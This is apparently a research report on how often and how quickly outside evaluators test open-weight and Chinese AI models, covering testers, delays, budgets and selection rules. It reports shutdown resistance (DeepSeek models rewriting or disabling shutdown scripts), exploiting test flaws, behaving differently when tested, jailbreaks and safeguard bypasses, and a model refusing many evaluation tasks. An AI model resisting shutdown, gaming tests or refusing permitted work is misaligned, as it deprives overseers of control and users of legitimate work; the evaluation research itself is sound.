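Testing so many models leaves little time for elicitation, and the Cybench results suggest this can matter a lot. The best Cybench score on Concordia's platform was 40%. In September 2025, CAISI had measured 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Concordia's report also included GPT-5, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the gap. The two testers may have given the models different tools, numbers of attempts or limits on text. The platform's scores are useful for spotting trends and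 comparing models tested in the same way, but they could badly understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

The advantage of a regular batch is that it puts a limit on the delay. If every report covers all the models released in a quarter, the delay for each one is

lag in days = days from release to the end of the quarter + days from then to publication

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 on May 29, 59 days after the quarter ended. The lag between a model's release and the announcement would be 8.4 weeks for a model released on March 31 and 21.1 weeks for one released on January 1. If the report included them, the lag was 17.4 weeks for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, and 10.3 weeks for MiniMax's M2.7, released on March 18.

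Even a 21-week delay is better than no test, and many models go untested when testers choose them one by one. But the limit holds only if Concordia includes every important model and keeps to its timetable. It launched a second version of the platform on July 19, 2026, and announced on August 12 that the risk indices had risen severalfold. Changes to the platform could account for some of the increase. No further update had appeared in the newsletter by the end of October.

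### Detailed tests of DeepSeek's models

Concordia's most thorough published test is of an update to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek released the update on August 13, 2026, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the update with the original V4 Pro from April, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

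V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. In hacking, it could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thinks it could help people without the relevant knowledge troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had a lot of chemistry knowledge but was not the strongest model on hazardous compounds.

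The most worrying result was that V4 Pro resisted shutdown. Without added guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia warns that the model often recognized that it was being tested, so its behavior elsewhere could differ. Concordia also checked the logs for refusals and cheating, which many benchmark comparisons do not do. It found some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment, but few actual shortcuts.

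Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people running the weights themselves can leave the guardrails out. The American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

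Concordia's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a serious outside test in hacking, biology and chemistry, and partly in autonomy. Unlike the companies that Reflection hired to test Beam, Concordia wrote and published its own report, and DeepSeek had no right to review or block the findings. The main gap is the lack of evidence about what V4 Pro could do after retraining, because Concordia worked entirely through an API.

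The test was also late. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, reported that from September 14 DeepSeek would send requests for V4 Pro to the newer V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek said was better overall. By the time Concordia published, most users of DeepSeek's own service had probably been using a different model for ten weeks. The results were still relevant to people running V4 Pro themselves, but V4 Pro was no longer the most capable model they could download from DeepSeek.

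Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, was much faster. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on October 17, and AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the group's results for the update on October 28, 1.6 weeks later. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, which suggests the model was mostly trying to finish its work.

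Fangcun says it began testing on October 4, almost two weeks before the update came out, so some runs may have used an earlier version. Like Apollo Research's scheming tests of Llama 3.1, the evaluations only loosely fit the definition of a serious test.

| Model | Release | Chinese test | Lag in weeks | Serious outside test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | Fudan, December 2024 | 10.4 to 14.7 | Doubtful |
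| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Concordia AI, November 26, 2026 | 19.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August update | August 13, 2026 | Concordia AI, November 26, 2026 | 15.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | October 17, 2026 | Fangcun AI, by October 28, 2026 | 1.6 | Doubtful |

### CAICT's tests and the checks before launch

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under China's industry ministry, runs the AI Safety Benchmark, which had produced its first results by April 2024 (Ding, 2024, *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark*). *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a CAICT report on AI safety governance, describes the benchmark as covering content, data security and ethics. CAICT also measures how often models make things up, and reports rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or sound.

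According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies could register their models for the first 2026 round of tests in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publish results. One category includes the safety of models that write code, so the tests may touch on hacking. But CAICT's description of the benchmark includes no measure of help with weapons, attacks on networks or long autonomous work. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. On this evidence, the program does not count as serious outside testing of dangerous abilities.

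The checks that Chinese law requires are also closer to safeguard tests than to tests of dangerous abilities. Before a company launches a generative AI service to the public, it must complete a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities. These checks mainly cover whether the service produces prohibited content, including political content, and whether it follows data rules. They apply to the service with its filters, not to the downloadable weights.

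Outsiders also learn little from the checks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine of those had results by launch. Many of the 857 were probably minor variants, and companies may have run private tests. Still, a mandatory assessment has not led companies to publish their results.

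### Independence from developers and the state

Concordia AI has the most explicit protections against interference by a developer. It designed the tests itself and agreed with DeepSeek in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. It may still hope for more work from DeepSeek and other developers, which would give it a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. It also has contacts among foreign developers, and Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the laboratory's risk framework together, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated testers.

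Fangcun says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. But in November it worked with Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside investor, to test Tencent's Hy4 model before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so it partly competes with the companies it tests. CAICT is the closest to both industry and government. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with its governance report, and its staff and Alibaba researchers together wrote the safety benchmark *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

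All of these bodies work under a government that wants Chinese AI to succeed, and they would probably struggle to publish results that the authorities wanted to suppress. Questions about independence also arise elsewhere, since CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill for early access.

The results published so far do not look like promotion for Chinese companies. In Concordia's first report, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, and the biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Concordia and Fangcun both reported that DeepSeek's models resisted shutdown.

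## Coverage and delay across all the releases

By December 6, 2026, outsiders had seriously tested at least 21 of the 29 flagship releases from June 2024 to October 2026. They measured hacking ability in 16, biological or chemical ability in seven and autonomy in six. Only about a third of the releases got their first test within four weeks. These figures are all minimums, because searching for every model by name would probably turn up more tests.

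### Which releases are on the list

The list consists of flagships that led or nearly led open-weight or non-Western models when they came out. A release nearly led if it scored within 3 points of the best open-weight or non-Western model at the time on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the index by an average of 8 points, or four months, so 3 points is about six weeks of progress. Releases that the index does not cover were judged by other rankings.

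The cutoff is approximate. Kimi K2.5's score of 148 has an uncertainty interval from 145 to 155. Epoch ranks Kimi K2.5 above GLM-5, but Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5 first among open-weight models in February 2026, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026).

Z.ai's GLM-4.6 misses the cutoff by more than a point, so the list excludes it and the older GLM-4.5. It also excludes MiniMax's M2.5, which Recode China AI describes as an incremental upgrade. These three models have no known serious outside tests, and adding them would lower coverage from 72% to 66%. The list omits DeepSeek-V3-0324 because R1 was DeepSeek's flagship at the time, and it omits the August update of V4 Pro because that model trailed other open-weight models. Llama 4, Mistral's later flagships and the Gulf models are left out until someone has searched for tests of them. The list ends in October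 2026 because later releases are too recent to judge.

### Tests outside the main cases

Outsiders tested GLM-5.3 for hacking more than almost any other release. Five organizations published results between September 17 and October 30, starting with CAISI. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's test. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios in July. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).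 The only known measurement of GLM-5.3's biological ability is in Concordia AI's November comparison.

GLM-5.2 did eventually get a biology test. In August the nonprofit SaferAI found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. SaferAI could not complete the hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 because that model refused too many tasks.

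The earlier GLM-5 was included in a study of how long a hacking task each model can complete, summarized in Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 452*. The researchers used seven existing benchmarks and 291 new tasks, with time estimates from ten security professionals. They put GLM-5 behind the best closed models by 5.7 months. The study probably came out by April 2026, since the newsletter is roughly weekly and issue 465 appeared in July.

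Contrary to the statement above, Kimi K3.1 Pro did have an outside test. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI had published one by December 6, but Artificial Analysis published hacking scores within about a day of first access, 11 days before Moonshot published the weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, compared with 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 41% for K3. In Moonshot's own test, V4.1 Flash had scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro. Although a standard index is a limited test, it meets the definition of a serious test.

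### The table of releases

Delay is the time from first access to first publication. "None found" comes with the date of a search for that model. "None known" means no test has come to light, but no such search was made. The last column covers all serious tests to date. "Biology" includes chemistry. The table dates OpenAI's study to August 5, 2025, when the company released gpt-oss. The model the study calls "Qwen3 Thinking" was probably the July version.

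| Release | First access | First serious outside test | Tester | Lag in weeks | Areas measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | June 27, 2025 | METR | 55.0 | Autonomy |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | August 2024 or later | *Cybench* | Under 6, or over 7 | Hacking |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | June 27, 2025 | METR | 40.1 | Autonomy |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | February 12, 2025 | METR | 6.9 | Autonomy |
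| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | METR | 6.3 | Autonomy, hacking |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | None known | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | METR | 4.3 | Autonomy, biology, hacking |
| Kimi K2 | July 11, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | OpenAI | 3.6 | Biology |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | OpenAI | 1.6 | Biology |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | CAISI | 5.7 | Hacking |
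| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | None known | | | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | METR | 1.9 | Autonomy, hacking |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | None known | | | |
| GLM-4.7 | December 22, 2025 | None known | | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | Unclear | | | |
| GLM-5 | February 11, 2026 | Probably by April 2026 | Study in *Import AI 452* | Probably under 12 | Hacking |
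| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 16, 2026 | None known | | | |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 18, 2026 | May 15, 2026 | Lee and Brumley | 8.3 | Hacking |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | March 31, 2026 | None known | | | |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | May 15, 2026 | Lee and Brumley | 5.4 | Hacking |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 or 21, 2026 | May 15, 2026 | Lee and Brumley | 3.5 | Hacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | CAISI | 1.0 | Hacking, biology |
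| GLM-5.2 | June 13, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | CAISI | 4.9 | Hacking, biology |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 1.0 | Hacking, biology |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 10, 2026 | None found, December 6 | | | |
| GLM-5.3 | By September 17, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | CAISI | Unclear | Hacking, biology |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October 24, 2026 | 2026 | Kang and colleagues | Unclear | Hacking |
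| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | October 17, 2026 | By October 24, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.0 or less | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | By October 24, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 0.1 or less | Hacking |

The list includes Muse Spark 1.2 because Meta later published its weights, although Meta may no longer be weakly tied. It also includes Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6 Plus, which were available only through an app or interface, because they are leading non-Western models.

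### Coverage by year, developer and risk area

| Group | Releases | Any serious test | Hacking | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026, to October | 15 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Moonshot | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
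| MiniMax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All releases | 29 | 21 (72%) | 16 (55%) | 7 (24%) | 6 (21%) |

The 100% coverage figure for 2024 is misleading because METR tested two of the four models more than nine months after their release, when Alibaba had already replaced them.

Alibaba's low coverage stands out more than that of any year. Alibaba and DeepSeek each have seven releases on the list, but outsiders are known to have tested only three of Alibaba's, compared with six of DeepSeek's. There is no published hacking score for any of Alibaba's seven, and no serious test of a Qwen flagship released after July 2025. Yet Qwen3.5-Plus ranked third among open-weight models in February 2026, and Qwen3.6 Plus narrowly led all non-Western models on Epoch's index when it came out. University benchmarks may well have included some of Alibaba's models, so a more thorough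 search should start with Alibaba's record.

Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 has full tests in all three areas, and the last of them came out on September 30, 2025, almost 18 weeks after the model's release. If Concordia's partial measurements of autonomy count, V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also have tests in all three areas.

Some of the blanks reflect unpublished testing, such as AISI's internal tests in 2025, more than a lack of testing. The count in the biology column is probably also too low, because Reflection AI compared thirteen models in November 2026 and very likely included Chinese flagships other than Kimi K3. If one of them was a Qwen model, Alibaba's record would also improve.

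### Why the median delay misleads

Among tested models with known dates, the median delay was between four and five weeks. Counting untested models as still waiting raises the median to between six and seven weeks.

The share of releases tested by a fixed deadline is more informative. It includes only releases whose deadline had passed by December 6, 2026. Models released in October had not yet reached a 12-week deadline, and counting only those that had already been tested would inflate the share. These figures exclude GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro because their release dates are unclear.

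| Deadline | Releases old enough to judge | Tested in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 27 | 8 or 9 | 30% or 33% |
| 12 weeks | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 26 weeks | 22 | 13 | 59% |

For the 12- and 26-week figures, we assume that the uncertain dates for Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-5 fall within 12 weeks. The 26-week share is slightly lower only because it covers fewer releases.

No release on the list got its first serious test between the 12th and 26th weeks. Outsiders tested each model within about three months or, except for the two old Qwen models, apparently not at all. Fudan's self-replication work on Qwen2.5-72B is the closest to a counterexample, but it may not count as serious. Within three months, developers have often released a successor, and testers move on to it. A model that has gone three months without a test is therefore unlikely to get one, even though people can keep using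 its weights indefinitely.

### How much the total depends on what counts

Ten of the 21 tested releases count as tested because of work that was mainly about something else. *Cybench* and *ExploitBench* each introduced a new benchmark and tried it on a range of models. OpenAI ran Kimi K2 and Qwen3 for comparison with its own model, Kang and colleagues were studying how to get more out of long runs, and Artificial Analysis routinely scores notable releases.

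| What counts as coverage | Releases covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only tests that set out to examine that model or its developer | 11 | 38% |
| Any serious outside test | 21 | 72% |
| Safeguard tests as well | At least 22 | At least 76% |
| Concordia AI's quarterly comparisons as well as serious tests | Up to 28 | Up to 97% |

Counting safeguard tests would add Kimi K2.5, the subject of at least one safety paper, and probably other models. The biology column would change most. GLM-5.2's biology test would date from July, when CAISI measured how readily it answered, instead of August, when SaferAI measured its ability.

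The 97% figure is based on the assumption that Concordia included every listed Chinese flagship released since its reports began, as well as the earlier Qwen3 models. If it did, Qwen3.5-Plus was first tested 14.6 weeks after release and Qwen3.6 Plus 8.4 weeks after release. Concordia could resolve much of the uncertainty about coverage by publishing a list of the models it tested and the test dates.

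The range from 38% to 97% mostly reflects differences in the depth of testing. A defender can see roughly where a model stands from its score in a large comparison. Unlike METR's reports on DeepSeek, such a score rarely shows how the model fails or what better software would change.

### Did testing get faster?

One CAISI report contains the hacking results for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with delays of 36.1, 17.9 and 5.7 weeks. When a tester publishes results for several models on the same day, older models have longer delays, so the decline across these three doesn't show that CAISI was getting faster. CAISI's delay eventually fell to 1.0 week for V4 Pro, which was not in that report. METR's June 2025 report on autonomy also covered several models at once, with delays of 55.0, 40.1 and 4.3 weeks.

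In CAISI's five reports before GLM-5.3, the delays for the newest model in each were 5.7, 5.1, 1.0, 4.9 and 1.0 weeks. CAISI can now publish within a week, but its delays show no steady trend.

Across all testers, the median delay to a first test fell from about 24 weeks for models released in 2024 to 4.0 weeks for 2025 releases and 3.5 weeks for 2026 releases. Most of the drop comes from the two older Qwen models. *Cybench* may have covered Llama 3.1 405B in under six weeks in 2024, which would mean quick tests were possible from the start.

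Delays changed differently in the other areas. METR's delay in testing autonomy fell to 1.9 weeks with Kimi K2 Thinking, and no later METR measurements of Chinese models are known. *How far behind are open models* reports a time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking. In biology, delays ranged from 1.6 weeks for Qwen3 in 2025 to 30.9 weeks for V4 Pro in 2026, with no clear trend.

### Were the fastest tests the narrowest?

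Among tests that focused on particular models, the faster ones generally covered less. The delays here run from the release of the newest open-weight model tested.

| Test | Lag in weeks | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on V4 Pro | 1.0 | One hacking benchmark, partly estimated, and general ability |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 1.0 | One hacking benchmark and one simulated network |
| METR on Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.9 | One estimate of autonomy |
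| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 4.9 | Two hacking benchmarks, hijacking, safeguards and general ability |
| NIST on DeepSeek's models | 5.7 | 19 benchmarks, including hacking, security and censorship |
| Concordia AI on V4 Pro's August update | 15.0 | Hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control |

But narrow tests were often slow. *ExploitBench* measures only one kind of hacking, yet its results for MiniMax M2.7 came out 8.3 weeks after the model's release, because the timing depended on when the researchers finished their benchmark. OpenAI's biology results for Qwen3 came out less than two weeks after that model's release, largely because OpenAI happened to be releasing its own model at the time.

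The pattern is a reason not to judge testers by speed alone. A one-week result on a single benchmark and a broad report three months later are useful for different purposes. V4 Pro is one of the few models that received both.

### Was hacking measured more often than biology?

Over the whole period, outsiders measured hacking ability in more than twice as many releases as biological ability. The gap appears mainly among the 2026 releases, where the count was eleven to four, compared with four to three among the 2025 releases. All three of the 2025 biology results come from a single OpenAI study.

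The two areas also have different testers. CAISI and UK AISI supplied much of the hacking column but nothing in the biology column, whose results come from OpenAI, Meta, SaferAI and Concordia.

Testing for autonomy has changed even more. METR measured six of the first twelve releases on the list and appears, from its log, to have measured none of the next seventeen. The long simulated attacks in the 2026 hacking tests partly fill this gap.

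### Comparison with developers that cooperate

METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models give a baseline for the delays. METR published its partnership reports on OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day each model was released. But its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a partnership, came out 5.6 weeks after release, a longer delay than for its R1-0528 result and almost as long as for its R1 report.

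METR's log of time horizons shows the same thing for later models. Kimi K2 Thinking waited 1.9 weeks. None of the next seven publicly released American models that METR added had a shorter wait:

| Model | Release | Added to METR's log | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 7.9 |
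| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | April 15, 2026 | 7.9 |

The larger difference is whether METR measured a model at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly released seven flagships between December 2025 and April 2026. By August, METR's log had time horizons for five of them, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 missing. Chinese developers released ten of the listed flagships in the same five months, and the log had none of them.

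## What the gaps show about evaluators' capacity and priorities

At least four things could explain gaps like the missing Chinese models in METR's log. Testers may lack the people and money to do more, or they may have decided that other models matter more. They may be unable to get the models in a form they can test. Or they may have run the tests and kept the results private. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

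| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Testers skip American models too, the best-funded tester publishes most, and cheap tests are the most common |
| Chosen priorities | The same kinds of models and risks go untested even when testers have time for them |
| Access | Testers skip models that are private or hard to host, and cover the rest |
| Unpublished testing | Results later come to light for models that seemed untested |

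Evaluators' priorities explain more of the gaps than their capacity or access does. Unpublished testing is the hardest explanation to judge, and it could change the assessment of the two governments.

### Money, staff and time

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. These different budget figures probably explain why comparisons with Britain differ. ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the British institute almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of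 $80 million to $90 million. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run its core tests on new American and foreign models, and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. IFP is not a neutral source, since it signed the letter asking Congress for more money, but the administration's own request is close to the lower figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a planned increase from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, partly to work on hacking, chemical and biological threats and to analyze leading Chinese models. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

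CAISI has also lost leaders. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer. ABC News reports that the next director resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Their departure would be a large loss for a center of this size.

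METR's progress reports for 2026 describe heavy hiring but give no headcount or budget. The nonprofit says the roughly 1,000 runs used to estimate a time horizon should in theory take about a day. In practice, its software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review any run that looks like cheating. With set-up and elicitation, the process takes at least one to two weeks.

At that rate, METR would have needed 29 to 58 weeks to measure all 29 releases on the list one at a time. The releases were spread over 124 weeks, so a single team doing nothing else could have covered them in less than half that period. But METR also added eight American models to its log between December 19, 2025 and May 8, 2026, and measuring the ten Chinese flagships released from December to April would have more than doubled that work. Limited capacity is a good explanation for why METR did not measure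 all ten, but a poor one for why it measured none, since a single model would have taken one to two weeks at its minimum pace.

METR's tasks would probably have suited these models well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly too easy for the best models, so METR needed to build longer tasks. That problem mostly affects frontier models. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of about an hour, so a successor would have needed one roughly 17 times as long to exceed that limit.

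The governments' records only partly fit the capacity explanation. AISI has the larger budget but has published two assessments of Chinese models to CAISI's six (both totals include their joint test of Kimi K3). A shortage of money should also push testers toward the cheapest tests, which are sets of biology questions, yet neither institute has published a biology capability score for any Chinese model on the list. CAISI would not have had to write all the questions itself. NIST (2026) lists access to private benchmarks as a benefit of its agreements with outside organizations, including the biology nonprofit SecureBio.

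A small center could easily afford to run a biology question set, but not a better test such as a trial with people in a laboratory. IFP's full budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running tests.

### Work inside the American labs

Demand for evaluators' time is also growing at the companies that cooperate with them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio as an evaluator, so biology specialists face the same competing demand.

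OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

These placements came too late to explain why METR's log had no Chinese model after November 2025, but they continue a shift that had begun by then. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from that November, describes an effort to expand its risk assessments across the industry and lists Kimi K2 Thinking among its recent tests. The next spring, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors AI agents. METR's *Progress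 Report* (2026) for March to June mentions no test of a Chinese model, and it calls regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than tests of single models at release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for the shift. A model can cause serious harm inside a company long before its release. The risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during it, so testers need deeper access.

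These are good reasons to put evaluators inside companies, but the first two barely apply to misuse of open weights. For that risk, the finished model is the right thing to test, because attackers download it and the developer's internal procedures no longer constrain them. Evaluators also need an invitation to work inside a company. If they move most of their people into the companies that invite them, companies with the weakest ties to evaluators will get even less attention, even though nobody has judged their models safer.

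### What each tester chooses to test

The three main testers have different selection rules, and each leaves out a different group of models.

| Tester | What it looks for | Tested, with published results | Examples of what the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Leading Chinese models, to compare with American ones | Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | Muse Spark Open, Beam, Mistral's models |
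| UK AISI | Candidates to lead open-weight models in hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Models that are strong in biology but not in hacking, and second-rank models |
| METR | Models whose results help assess autonomy risk | Six releases on the list, up to Kimi K2 Thinking | Models well behind the best closed ones |

CAISI's rule follows from its mandate. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the center. One was tracking competition between the United States and China, and the other four were about spreading, securing and protecting American AI. None was about misuse of open-weight models. CAISI therefore has little reason to examine a French or Emirati model, even if an attacker could download it as easily as a Chinese one.

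The same presentation suggests why the published reports contain no biology scores. It lists "Rapid-fire Evaluation of PRC Frontier Models" separately from national security evaluations, which cover hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI leads a task force for the national security evaluations, whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The task force aims, among other things, to pass findings to national security agencies. Biology results for the Chinese models may therefore exist but go to officials instead of the public. There can be good reasons to withhold such results, since some findings could help an attacker. Anthropic gives the same reason for withholding some of its safety information.

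AISI pays attention to both groups of developers. In its list of posts for 2026, up to October 26, four entries name particular closed American models in their titles or summaries, and two name Chinese open-weight models. One of the four is about an incident during testing, so the difference in capability tests is small, but both entries on Chinese models are about hacking.

METR says that it gives priority to evaluations used to assess autonomy risks. It also says that it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity, which probably explains its tests of the older Qwen models. When it moved to new tasks, METR left out some models because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to change its estimate of the overall trend. That reason is sensible for a study of how fast the best AI is improving, but weaker when the purpose is to learn what publicly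 downloadable models can do.

METR's log also lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so nationality alone doesn't explain its omissions. These were among the strongest American models of the spring, so distance from the frontier can't explain their absence. METR probably left them out because it had limited capacity or because its tasks were nearly saturated.

Kimi K2.5 is the clearest example of a gap that the selection rules do not explain. It led open-weight models at its release in January 2026 and was the best Chinese model until V4 Pro, so it met CAISI's selection rule. CAISI tested it but published only a combined score, in the V4 Pro evaluation.

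### Access to the models

Private weights could explain at most three of the eight releases without a known serious test. Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen3-Max or Qwen3.6 Plus, and Meta did not release those of Muse Spark 1.2 until October 15. The other five (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus) were available to download. Private weights also did not rule out testing, because outsiders published hacking results for both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro before Moonshot released their weights.

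Closed models do limit which tests an outsider can run. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, cannot be downloaded, so testers must send their questions to a service that hosts it. METR could not use its private tasks unless that service kept no data. Public tests avoid this problem, but a hacking test may break a service's terms of use. NIST lists a waiver of such terms among the benefits of its agreements with American developers. A tester without such an agreement risks losing its account partway through a test.

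Access affects how thoroughly a model is tested, even when it doesn't prevent testing. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. With open weights, an institute can run a model without relying on the developer or an outside host. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. It chose a version that stores the weights at lower precision, apparently the one Z.ai serves.

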